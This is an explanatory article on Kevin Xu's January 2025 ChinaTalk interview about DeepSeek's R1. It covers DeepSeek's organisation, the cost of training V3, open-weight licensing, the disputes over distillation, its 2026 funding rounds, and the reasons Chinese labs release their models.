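# Kevin Xu on ChinaTalk: DeepSeek and Chinese Open-Weight AI

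## The interview, the speakers and the events behind it

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng, who made his money with the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it in 2023. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a language model that roughly matched o1, then one of the strongest models from the American company OpenAI. Anyone could download R1 for free. Zhao (2025) reported in *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek*, for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, that within days DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of the iPhone charts in both China and the United States.

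ChinaTalk is an American podcast and newsletter about Chinese technology and politics. On 30 January 2025 it published "DeepSeek: What It Means and What Happens Next", a 71-minute conversation between its host, Jordan Schneider, and Kevin Xu, an investor and newsletter writer. The transcript followed on chinatalk.media on 1 February. It was one of nine pieces that ChinaTalk filed under DeepSeek in thirteen days. Xu returned to the show on 12 March 2026 for "Why it Sucks to Work in AI in China + Open Source", which he and Schneider recorded live on the newsletter platform Substack. That conversation was mostly about how hard it is for Chinese AI companies to earn money.

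The transcript, ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, contains two slips. Xu appears to include "Drupal", a program for building websites, in a list of Chinese AI labs. He probably said Zhipu, a Beijing lab. The machine transcript of a later interview with him, Differential Understanding's *Sovereign AI, Open Source, and the Gulf's Big Bet*, also has "Drupal" in a passage about Zhipu's stock market listing. In the second slip, Xu praised the American AI company Anthropic for working with the "Nuclear Review Commission" to test its models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. He seems to have meant the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors. A reader pointed out in the comments that Anthropic's partner is the National Nuclear Security Administration, which deals with nuclear security and non-proliferation.

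### Schneider and Xu

Schneider founded ChinaTalk and is its editor-in-chief, according to Sebastian Mallaby's introduction in *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*. In *DeepSeek*, on the website Lawfare, which also carries the podcast, Schneider lists his earlier employers as the Chinese video company Kwai, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group. At the time of the interview he was also an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, according to its *DeepSeek DeepDive + Hands-On With Operator + Hot Mess Express!* (2025). He said in the interview that he supported US export controls, which restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

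Xu was born in China, moved to Canada as a child and later settled in the United States. He told Differential Understanding that his first job after college was on Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, and that he then did mostly press work at the Commerce Department and the White House. He later moved into technology, and by 2019 he was general manager of global strategy and operations at PingCAP, according to CNCF's *How PingCAP's TiKV is set to process transactions from China's 800 million* (2019). PingCAP is a Chinese company whose database is open source, so anyone may use, change and share its code. Xu then ran international expansion strategy at GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. He now writes the newsletter Interconnected, in English and Chinese, and runs an investment fund, Interconnected Capital.

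Much of what he told Schneider draws on this career. He described Chinese engineers who fix bugs in the middle of the night for foreign users of their free software, and who care more about a Silicon Valley company adopting their database than about payment. PingCAP makes such a database, so he is close to a first-hand witness on this point. He also judged the timing of DeepSeek's announcements as a former press officer would. He admitted that he knew less about other matters. When asked what Beijing's new interest in DeepSeek would lead to, he said he had no idea, and he made a similar disclaimer about military technology.

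Xu (2025) published his main opinion of DeepSeek on 3 January 2025, a few weeks before the interview and before the release of R1 and the market panic that followed. In *DeepSeek's Three Idiosyncratic Advantages*, he argued from the company's previous model that few other labs anywhere share its circumstances. ChinaTalk published an excerpt later that month in *DeepSeek's Edge*.

He did have money at stake. Xu (2025), in *2024 Annual Letter*, listed his fund's holdings on 1 January 2025:

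- GitLab, Elastic and Twilio, which sell software to businesses and developers;
- Nebius and Kingsoft Cloud, which rent out computing power;
- Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that also runs data centres;
- Entergy, an electric utility.

Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most AI models, was not on the list. Cheap models that anyone may run tend to help companies that sell related software and computing, and in his letter, Xu gives the spread of AI among businesses as a reason for his choices. His enthusiasm for open models therefore suited his portfolio. Kingsoft Cloud is a Chinese company whose large shareholders include Xiaomi, which Xu recommended in the interview as a company to watch in AI.

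The overlap came up again in mid-2025, when he praised Chinese open models, including Alibaba's, in Interconnected's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*. His fund held Alibaba shares on 1 July of that year (Xu, *Q2 2025 Update*, 2025). By 30 June 2026, the fund listed no Chinese companies (Interconnected, *H1 2026 Performance Update*, 2026). Self-interest is a weaker explanation for another of his claims in the interview, that export controls had held Chinese labs back.

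### From V3 to the interview

The events that the two men discussed took about five weeks.

- 26 December 2024: DeepSeek (2024) announced V3, the general-purpose model that underlies R1. It had put the model's files online on Christmas Day without any documentation, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, noted.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek (2025) released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Donald Trump began his second term as US president the same day. In Beijing, Liang was one of nine people who spoke at a closed meeting with Premier Li Qiang, according to Business Recorder's *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*. Li was collecting comments on the draft of the government's annual work report. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek founder becomes a guest* names two bankers, two robotics experts and a world-champion gymnast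 among the other speakers, and nobody else from a company that builds language models.
- 21 January: Trump presented the Stargate project together with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the leaders of the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle, as Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI's Stargate may be tech's biggest gamble ever*, reported. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) put the plan at $500 billion over four years for AI infrastructure in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately.
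- 27 January: Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any US company up to then, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. The chip designer Broadcom fell by more than 19%, as Fortune's *DeepSeek* (2025) reported. On the same day Trump told a gathering of Republican members of Congress that DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries", though he also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI.
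- 29 January: Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, accused DeepSeek of theft at his confirmation hearing in the Senate. The Commerce Department administers the export controls.

Schneider played recordings of both Trump and Lutnick during the interview, so he and Xu were talking within about a day of the hearing.

### Did DeepSeek time R1 for the inauguration?

Some observers did not think it was a coincidence that R1 was released on the day of Trump's inauguration. In *DeepSeek*, an article ChinaTalk published four days before the interview, the AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang wrote that the release was "clearly intended to rattle the public's confidence" in American leadership in AI. They cited the precedent of Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, which had launched a product while Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, was visiting China. They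 added that DeepSeek had already published test results for a preview of R1 in November, which suggests that it had some freedom in choosing when to release the finished model. Neither doubted that the technology was real.

Xu called the idea a conspiracy theory, like the rumour that High-Flyer had bet on a fall in Nvidia's shares. He thought that a company seeking attention in the West would have picked other days. DeepSeek announced V3 on the day after Christmas, when hardly any Western journalists are working, and released R1 on a day when the American press was focused on Trump. Most people in the West then took a week to grasp what R1 meant. According to Xu, the only date that really affects when Chinese labs release their work is Lunar New Year, because engineers want to ship before they go home for the holiday, much as American companies try to finish before Christmas. In 2025 the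 holiday fell on 29 January, nine days after R1's release.

He repeated the argument in mid-2025, in an Interconnected account of how Alibaba's AI team reacted to R1. The team cancelled its holiday travel, slept at the office and released a competing model on 28 January, Lunar New Year's Eve. This is weak evidence for the habit Xu described, since Alibaba was hurrying to answer DeepSeek and would presumably have done so in any month.

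The holiday explains why R1 appeared in the second half of January, but not why it appeared on Monday the 20th rather than, say, the following Thursday, so Heim and Huang's explanation remains possible. Other motives would fit the date equally well. Hugging Face's *Curiosity, Open Source, and Timing* suggested that DeepSeek used the quiet week before the holiday to outshine its Chinese rivals. Liang also had his appointment with the premier that day. Geopolitechs puts the release at around noon and says that he left for the leadership compound directly afterwards. Noon in Beijing was eleven at night on 19 January in Washington, thirteen hours before Trump took the oath. A founder about to meet the head of government has an obvious reason to want his new product out first, but the only evidence for this motive, too, is that the dates coincide.

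Xu's explanation doesn't assume a hidden motive, and it fits the release of V3 as well as R1's. Heim and Huang didn't have enough evidence to say "clearly". The idea that DeepSeek meant to spoil the Stargate announcement is even weaker, since Stargate was announced a day after R1 came out. Xu thought Stargate had instead drawn attention to DeepSeek, because it made people wonder whether AI really needed $500 billion and so made them much more interested in a model that had reportedly cost very little to train.

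### Weights, hosting and what "open" means

Perplexity, an American AI search company, was one of the first businesses to use R1 in its own product. It was free to download R1's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine how it responds to a given text. These come in very large files. V3, which has the same basic design, has 671 billion weights, and Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, measured its files at 687.9 gigabytes. Perplexity hosted R1 itself, which means that it copied the weights onto servers in the United States and ran the model there to answer its customers' questions. The questions therefore do not pass through DeepSeek's computers, and DeepSeek receives no fee. DeepSeek also cannot alter or withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded.

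DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive licence that software developers have used for decades. It lets anyone modify the model and sell services that run on it. DeepSeek also explicitly permitted distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

A company that prefers not to run servers can pay for an API, which lets its programs send requests to a model on someone else's machines. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for API access to R1. A token is a word or part of one. Microsoft offered R1 on its cloud service Azure within days. Customers can use a closed model only through an API or an app. OpenAI's customers, for example, could send questions to o1 but could not get a copy of the model.

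Both speakers and DeepSeek call R1 "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact. The term "open source" comes from software, where it means that anyone can read the code, change it and rebuild the program from scratch. Outsiders can run R1 and train it further, but they cannot reproduce it or inspect the texts it learned from. DeepSeek has disclosed only the quantity and languages of the training data, according to OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*.

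Where a model runs also affects what it will say. After training a model on a huge body of text, a lab shapes its behaviour, including which questions it refuses, in a later stage called post-training. The results are stored in the weights, so every copy of the model includes them, whereas a filter on DeepSeek's website only affects people who use the model there. Xu believed that most of the political censorship happened in the website's filters and a smaller part in the weights, based partly on models he had run on his own laptop. An ordinary laptop cannot hold R1 at full size. He was presumably testing one of the six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and released with it, so his test is weaker evidence about R1 than he implied.

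### What was in dispute

Xu and Schneider kept returning to three questions. The first was whether DeepSeek is an exception. Xu thought so, because a hedge fund pays for its research and it doesn't need to sell anything, and he warned against reading a Chinese national strategy into its success. The second was why Chinese labs give their weights away and whether they will continue. Xu stressed the pride of Chinese engineers and the government's favorable statements about open source, while Schneider expected Beijing to restrict releases once the models became powerful enough to worry it. The third was what the United States should do. Schneider favored strict export controls. Xu agreed that the controls had slowed Chinese labs, but he hoped the two countries could treat AI for medicine and business differently from AI for war.

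## Is DeepSeek an exception among AI labs?

In the ChinaTalk interview, Xu compared DeepSeek to a university research lab. He argued that it was an exception among AI labs because it was under no pressure to earn money, ran its own data centre, and could publish as much of its work as it liked.

### How the oddities were supposed to help

High-Flyer, a quantitative fund that uses computer programs to choose its trades, paid for DeepSeek. Xu believed that DeepSeek had no revenue targets and probably no sales team, and he estimated that it charged barely more than its costs for its API. Liang had described his pricing similarly in July 2024, in a rare interview with Lily Yu of the Chinese publication Waves. He also told Yu that he had no plans to raise money in the short term, and that the problem had never been money but the ban on shipments of advanced chips. Xu added that Liang had once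 approached venture capitalists and failed to raise any money, so DeepSeek's independence was partly an accident.

Xu argued that this helps research by speeding up experiments. Nobody knows how to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in all areas, so a lab has to try many ideas, and most of them fail. If researchers have to wait two weeks for chips to test a hunch, the lab tests few hunches. Xu thought that DeepSeek's researchers got chips almost at once and were not penalized for failure.

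He was judging from outside, but a story Liang told Yu fits his account. A young researcher wanted to redesign attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it. A model keeps a record of those earlier words in memory as it writes, and the new design stores a compressed version. DeepSeek formed a team around the idea and spent months getting it to work. By Yu's figures, the new design needs 5 to 13% of the memory the usual design uses. Another AI researcher told Yu that most companies would have stopped such a project before it started, because few people had the confidence to change that part of the model.

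The data centre mattered because a trading firm profits from getting the most speed out of its machines. Xu guessed that High-Flyer had run its own since about 2019, and he thought the skill carried over to AI. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) supports him. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, in groups of eight. Links within a group carry about three times as much data per second as links between groups. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case 37 billion out of 671 billion. The weights a token needs may sit in several groups, and without special measures the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as computing. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that lets the chips do both at once and sends each token to no more than four groups. They designed it around their own cluster's wiring, which a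 lab that rents its chips may not be able to choose.

Xu also said that the engineers had worked "a layer below CUDA", Nvidia's software for programming its chips, to control the hardware more directly. He was basically right, but he attributed this to the R1 paper, and the passage is in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The report describes custom instructions in PTX, Nvidia's low-level language. The work was narrower than Xu made it sound, since DeepSeek used these instructions for moving data between chips. Using PTX also did not make the company less dependent on Nvidia.

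Xu says openness helped mainly with hiring, because many engineers will accept less pay at a lab that shares its work. DeepSeek was not poor, though. A company can give researchers chips without a wait only if it has plenty of them, and DeepSeek's parent had publicly acknowledged owning 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. ChinaTalk noted in its introduction to the translation of Yu's interview that Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, guessed DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 chips of the newer generation that includes the H800.

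### Early OpenAI and SMIC

Schneider saw early OpenAI as a precedent for DeepSeek. In 2019, when a journalist asked Sam Altman how OpenAI would make money, he said in effect that he had no idea. OpenAI had about 150 people in 2020, roughly the number of engineers at DeepSeek at the time of the interview. Both companies chose to rely on very young staff. Schneider quoted a headhunter who said that DeepSeek wanted people with three to five years of experience at most and turned away anyone with more than eight. DeepSeek had no performance targets and did not make teams compete with one another. Xu added that OpenAI had hired young people partly out of necessity, because experienced researchers around 2016 did not want to be seen working on AGI.

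Xu assumed that the big Chinese companies offered more than DeepSeek could, but Schneider had read that DeepSeek outbid them, which is easier when hiring a 25-year-old than someone with ten years at Meta. Either way, DeepSeek pays much less than its American rivals. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that salaries for early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

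Schneider's comparison somewhat weakens Xu's case, although he did not offer it as an objection. If DeepSeek in 2025 resembled OpenAI in 2020, it was a familiar type of lab, small and funded by a patron, and one might expect it to change as OpenAI did. OpenAI turned to Microsoft because its research needed more computing power than donations could buy.

Xu compared DeepSeek with SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SMIC hired Liang Mong-song, a veteran of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC who had already helped Samsung catch up with TSMC. Xu argued that this made sense because SMIC was trying to do something others had already done, and one or two people who know how it works can bring in the talent, equipment and state subsidies. In AI, the leading labs are only six to nine months ahead of one another and nobody knows what comes next, so experience matters much less.

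This contrast is too simple. R1 was itself an attempt to match an existing product, OpenAI's o1. In 2024 Liang estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result, and he described DeepSeek's work as closing that gap. Xu also mentioned that Xiaomi had just poached a key author of the V3 paper to run its AI division. Like SMIC, Xiaomi wanted someone who had already done the work.

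### What V3 cost

Much of the panic of January 2025 came from the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates this figure by multiplying the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour's use of one chip) by $2, the assumed hourly price of renting an H800.

| Stage of training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
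| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

With 2,048 chips, the pre-training would take about 54 days. The number of GPU-hours is credible, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training costs to a model of V3's size and gets about 2.5 million. It estimates the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing. It also concludes that V3 follows the same scaling laws as other models, and that DeepSeek found an especially economical design within them. Other labs could therefore copy the design once DeepSeek had published it.

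DeepSeek says in the same paragraph that the total excludes its earlier research and its test runs on designs, methods and data. Those are the quick experiments that Xu thought were the company's main advantage and believed had made V3 possible. The total also omits salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an earlier model in the R1 series, and the $10,000 for post-training can hardly cover the cost of building that model.

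Xu called the numbers "obviously cherry-picked". That is a little harsh on DeepSeek, which had openly stated what it was counting. The mistake was comparing the rent for one successful training run with Stargate's $500 billion budget for building data centres.

### Did DeepSeek copy American models?

If DeepSeek took its abilities from American models, its organisation would explain less of its success. Lutnick had alleged theft without giving details, but the accusations became more specific in 2026. OpenAI accused Chinese competitors of distillation on 12 February, Anthropic did the same on 23 February, and the White House alleged "industrial-scale campaigns" on 23 April, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*.

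Anthropic's accusation has the best public evidence behind it. According to a Fudan University commentary on the dispute, Anthropic said that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used large numbers of fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude and had trained their own models on the results. Anthropic runs the service, so it can see what each account sends. But it also competes with these labs, and outsiders have to trust its reading of its own records. The 16 million figure is a total for all three labs and does not measure how much their models gained from the exchanges. Anthropic made the accusation in February 2026, more than a year after DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, so it does not establish how DeepSeek trained those models.

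Distillation is common. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that AI companies generally distil one another's models, and when a lawyer asked whether his own company, xAI, had done this to OpenAI, he answered "Partly." Interconnects' *The distillation panic* quotes the exchange and argues that Anthropic's real complaint is about how the Chinese labs got access. (Interconnects is the American researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter and is unrelated to Xu's Interconnected.) LawAI, a legal research institute, agrees that the practice is normal but thinks some Chinese developers have gone well beyond what is usual. How much they gained is harder to establish. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the benefits vary widely between abilities and are greatest where a lab has not yet built its own way of training for a skill.

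In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, Xu (2026) answered the charge in June, after visiting most of the leading Chinese labs, including the three that Anthropic had named. He argued that these three labs distil because they lack good data, and that they lack it because they are independent. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi can train their models on material from their other businesses, much as Google can use YouTube. The independent labs cannot, and China has no equivalent of the American companies that pay programmers and consultants to produce training data. A researcher told Xu that his team had tried some Chinese suppliers and found the quality too poor. So a few labs take a shortcut, and Xu objects when people in Washington attribute it to China as a whole.

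The explanation is plausible and consistent with Xu's earlier interview, in which his one piece of advice for the Chinese government was to release more high-quality data. But it rests on three cases, and Xu concedes in his Interconnected post that the big companies may also distil and not have been caught. His account is also hard to reconcile with his earlier view of DeepSeek. In January 2025 he saw its independence as the source of its strength and as something that made it unlike other Chinese labs. By June 2026 he was grouping it with Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, and treating independence as a handicap they all shared.

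### From hedge-fund money to outside investors

Xu gave DeepSeek "a good chance" of keeping its structure for "at least another year or two". The structure lasted about seventeen more months. In April 2026, DeepSeek opened talks with investors about raising a reported $300 million or more at a valuation of $10 billion, according to The Decoder. The round closed in June and raised about 25 times that amount. A second round, twice as large as the first, followed in the autumn.

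| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | 350 to 400 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
| From Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| From the battery maker CATL and its affiliates | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Share from state-backed investors | 2% | 27% |

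Liang was the largest investor in the first round, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money. The online retailer JD.com, the games company NetEase and the investment firm IDG Capital each invested about 3 billion yuan, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). A Chinese luggage maker publicly confirmed the deal because it had invested indirectly through a subsidiary and had to inform its shareholders, as Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reported.

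Talks over the second round paused in July after a transcript of remarks by Liang spread online, according to Fortune (2026). DeepSeek was then seeking at least 10 billion yuan and eventually raised ten times that. The new investors included the state-owned phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom and the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT, according to 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026), which relays reporting by the American outlet The Information.

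DeepSeek raised more than 150 billion yuan over two rounds, although its founder, Liang, had said that money was never the problem. According to reports on both rounds, the money is for computing power, model development and recruitment. Computing came first in the autumn, according to *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. DeepSeek is building a large data centre in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, and an analyst quoted in the report expected the leading Chinese models to grow several times larger within a year. The hedge fund High-Flyer could pay for DeepSeek in 2024 but not for what Liang wanted to build in 2026. High-Flyer returned 56.6% in 2025 and manages about $10 billion, by Catenaa's figures, but the second round alone raised more than that, and most of the fund's money presumably belongs to its clients.

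Xu thought that if Washington loosened its chip controls, DeepSeek would rush to buy Nvidia's products and quickly need a great deal of money. He was right that the need for computing power would end DeepSeek's reliance on High-Flyer, but accounts of the two funding rounds point to the growing size of models as the reason, not to any change in American rules.

Liang has kept control of DeepSeek. In the first funding round, outside investors had to put their money into a partnership he manages. They got no votes and cannot sell for five years. The exception was the state's AI investment fund, which bought voting shares directly. The second round worked the same way, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (Guo, 2026), so most of the state-backed money in it bought no votes either. The AI fund holds only 0.39% of the company, according to China.com. Liang's total stake, direct and indirect,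 fell from 84.3% in April (DoNews) to about 67.4% in November (Ifeng). Before the first round, he told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

DeepSeek has started to chase revenue, although its non-voting shareholders can't make Liang do so. In November 2026 it began to sell search, text recognition and speech tools for an extra fee, and its API costs twice as much at busy times as at quiet ones. In *压力给到梁文锋一边了*, Song (2026) argues that the company has put commerce ahead of leading the field since it took outside money. Song's evidence is that R1 ranked second on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in January 2025, while V4.1 Flash ranked fourteenth in October 2026. The comparison is unfair, since Flash is DeepSeek's cheaper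 line and a new version of its flagship had yet to appear. The new charges are better evidence that Xu's claim of "no pressure to commercialize whatsoever" is out of date.

A stock market listing would add to the pressure. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) cites a September Reuters report that DeepSeek had hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on the Shanghai exchange's STAR Market for technology companies. Guo noted in November that a source had confirmed the hiring to the Chinese press. DeepSeek has not announced the listing's date or size.

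Schneider pointed out that OpenAI had lost much of its senior research staff as its young recruits grew older and richer. He thought DeepSeek was at the start of the same cycle because rivals would offer its researchers so much money. His forecast has largely come true. 金融界's *新股消息* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Xiaomi have hired away some of DeepSeek's core researchers, and it lists keeping staff as one purpose of the second round. DeepSeek had about 300 employees in September 2026 and was looking for 150 more. It is still small for a company worth 615 billion yuan, but it has outgrown the group of about 150 engineers that Schneider had compared with early OpenAI.

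### Moonshot, Z.ai and Qwen

Other Chinese labs have since done well without DeepSeek's advantages. In June 2026 investors valued Moonshot at $30 billion, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, was worth $95 billion on the Hong Kong stock exchange, against about $59 billion for DeepSeek after its first round, by Jiang's figures. Xu had named both as labs that answered to investors and had to hire well-known people to impress them. Valuations are weak evidence of research quality, and the use of models is better evidence. Developers often take an open-weight model and train it further for their own purposes. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the share of new models made this way from Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Alibaba is one of China's largest companies, the kind of place where Xu expected commercial goals to get in the way.

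So a Chinese lab did not need a hedge fund, its own data centre or freedom from investors to build a model that people around the world wanted to use. By mid-2025, Xu was writing about a Chinese "structural advantage" in open models, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier advice not to generalise from DeepSeek. His claim still holds in a narrower form. DeepSeek's organisation was unusual in January 2025, and this probably helps explain why it redesigned parts of the language model that other Chinese companies were content to copy. DeepSeek then published the designs, so its rivals could use them without having the same organisational freedom.

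## Why Chinese labs release their weights, and whether they will continue

DeepSeek could afford to release R1's weights for free because a hedge fund financed it. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai answer to shareholders, but they release weights too. Xu attributes much of this to the culture of Chinese engineers, though he also makes a commercial argument. Some analysts in Washington see it as a government strategy.

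### The engineers' motives

In the January 2025 interview, Xu described a feeling among Chinese engineers called *kaiyuan qinghuai*, or "open source ethos". They had learned much of their trade from free Western software, and six or seven years earlier many of them had begun to want the world to use their own software. They knew that foreigners often dismissed Chinese technology as stolen, and giving away good code that anyone can inspect is an effective way to respond.

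Xu gave the background in March 2026, in a long history of Chinese open source for Interconnected. At first, Chinese companies mostly used open-source software rather than contributing to it. In 2008 Alibaba ran on IBM servers, Oracle databases and EMC storage, which were expensive and could not keep up with the growth of its shopping site. Its founder, Jack Ma, gave a psychologist named Wang Jian 1 billion yuan a year to replace all three. Many of Alibaba's engineers resented this because they had built their careers on IBM and Oracle certificates. By mid-2013 the company had switched off its last IBM minicomputer and moved its core advertising system from Oracle to MySQL, a free database. Oracle also owned MySQL by then, so the move had little to do with patriotism.

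Xu credits Kaiyuanshe ("Open Source Society"), which volunteers founded in 2014, with teaching Chinese programmers how to propose changes to other people's code, review them constructively and keep a community going. Using free software doesn't teach these skills. He sees the results in how Chinese labs now deal with their users. After Moonshot released a reasoning model in November 2025, its founder, Yang Zhilin, and his colleagues answered questions in English on Reddit.

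Huawei had less choice about releasing its code. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department blacklisted it, which cut it off from American chips and Google's Android ecosystem. Over the next sixteen months it published the code of a server operating system, a database, an AI framework and a phone operating system, since all of them needed outside developers. Officials took up open source even later, according to Xu. In 2021 the industry ministry mentioned it 27 times in a five-year plan and set a target of two or three open-source communities with "global influence" by 2025.

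Only part of this history concerns an ethos, since Alibaba wanted to cut costs and Huawei wanted to survive. The better evidence for an ethos comes from individual researchers. Lily Ottinger, a ChinaTalk writer who has visited Chinese labs, said in *Kimi and Xi*, a July 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, that researchers there had told her openness was "in our blood". But American researchers learned from the same free software, and OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed, so a love of open source can't explain the difference by itself. The wish for recognition might, because American engineers don't have to convince anyone that their country can invent things.

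That wish is in tension with open source, as both men noticed. Xu said that engineers at open-source conferences group themselves by programming language more than by nationality. Yet the Chinese engineers also want to prove something about China. Schneider noticed a change of emphasis between two long interviews with Liang, DeepSeek's founder. In 2023 Liang talked about what his models would give to humanity, and in July 2024 about showing that Chinese engineers were capable of "hardcore innovation". Xu thought the two attitudes could coexist. For the moment they support each other, since an engineer who wants foreigners to admire his code has to share it. They would conflict if Beijing decided that a model was too valuable to share.

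### Selling what is free

The notes to Xu's March 2026 appearance on ChinaTalk give a more practical reason. Chinese AI companies have less computing power than Western ones, more political constraints and a much weaker market for business software at home, so open source is one of the few real ways for them to win users abroad. In his history, Xu adds that the Chinese economy is growing slowly and that the label "China" puts off many foreign customers. Free weights help with these customers because they can test a model on their own servers first.

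A lab earns nothing when people download its weights, so it has to sell something alongside them. The simplest product is hosting. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, has more than two trillion weights. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria attributed to Xu a rough estimate that the machines to run it would cost a couple of million dollars. Most people who want to use the model will therefore pay a host by the token, and Moonshot is one of the hosts they can choose. Moonshot also opened its service before publishing the weights, which it planned to do on 27 July, so it had no competition in hosting the model in the meantime.

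Labs can also charge for convenience. OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, became very popular in early 2026 but was hard to set up. Moonshot and MiniMax were among the first to offer it ready to use on their own platforms, and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu soon followed. MiniMax also has consumer products, which can bring in subscriptions. Z.ai installs its models on customers' own machines and sells to government bodies.

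Finally, a lab could write a licence that lets most people use its weights for free but charges large companies a fee. DeepSeek and Z.ai gave up that option when they chose the MIT licence, as did Alibaba for the Qwen models it released under Apache 2.0, which is similarly permissive.

Schneider doubted in July 2026 that this was a viable business. To earn much from hosting, a lab needs enough chips to serve its customers, and Chinese labs are short of them. They also undercut one another's prices. Z.ai's shares had fallen by 45% in a month, which Schneider attributed to Kimi K3. Xu accepts that open labs lose revenue in the short term but thinks the reputation they gain is worth it. That is easier to believe of Alibaba, whose cloud business can gain customers as a result, than of a start-up.

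### The case for a state strategy

In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) argues that Beijing has organised its AI industry around open models, and that two cycles make this worthwhile. In the digital cycle, labs publish models, developers everywhere adapt them, and the labs learn from one another's improvements. In the physical cycle, Chinese factories and logistics firms use cheap models and collect data that nobody can scrape from the internet. That data improves the models, which the factories then use more widely. One factory in Guangdong trained a quality-inspection system on footage from its cameras and cut equipment repairs by 20%. Small, specialised models like this need few advanced chips, so US export controls have little effect on them.

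The Chinese government supports open-source AI. Its 2017 AI plan encouraged open-source platforms, as did later plans. Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have put millions into open-source AI, and three poorer provinces offered cloud companies discounts of up to half on electricity. The state also subsidises the use of models that are already cheap.

The physical cycle has a gap because a factory that downloads Qwen and trains it on its own footage doesn't have to share the footage or the improved model with Alibaba. The factory gains, and perhaps China does, but the lab that paid for the original model may get nothing. A government pursuing a national strategy could accept that, but a company needs another reason to release its weights. The paper leaves open whether China's openness is a preference or an adaptation to necessity.

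Xu replies that "the bureaucrats followed the code and the community". *Made in China 2025*, the government's best-known industrial plan, published in 2015, did not mention open source. When officials did intervene, they were clumsy. In 2020 the industry ministry chose Gitee, a Chinese imitation of GitHub, as the national platform. Developers copied their projects to it but kept working on GitHub.

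The Gitee story is a good one, but Xu is a former GitHub executive and not a neutral witness. He also dates the government's interest in open source too late. In the early 2000s the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched Red Flag Linux, a state-funded attempt to replace Microsoft Windows, and the 2017 AI plan came four years before the document that Xu treats as the turning point. Officials had wanted open source for a long time, but they contributed much less to making it work.

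### How many people use the models?

Adoption matters to both the commercial and the strategic argument. Luong collects most of the adoption figures, which stop at the end of 2025, before Kimi K3 was released.

| Measure | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models | Chinese models overtook American ones in August 2025 and took seven of the top ten places that November and December | Whether anyone used the files; one popular tool can fetch the same model many times |
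| Models that developers built on Qwen and shared there | More than 100,000 | Versions that companies keep private; the total may include mere compressed copies |
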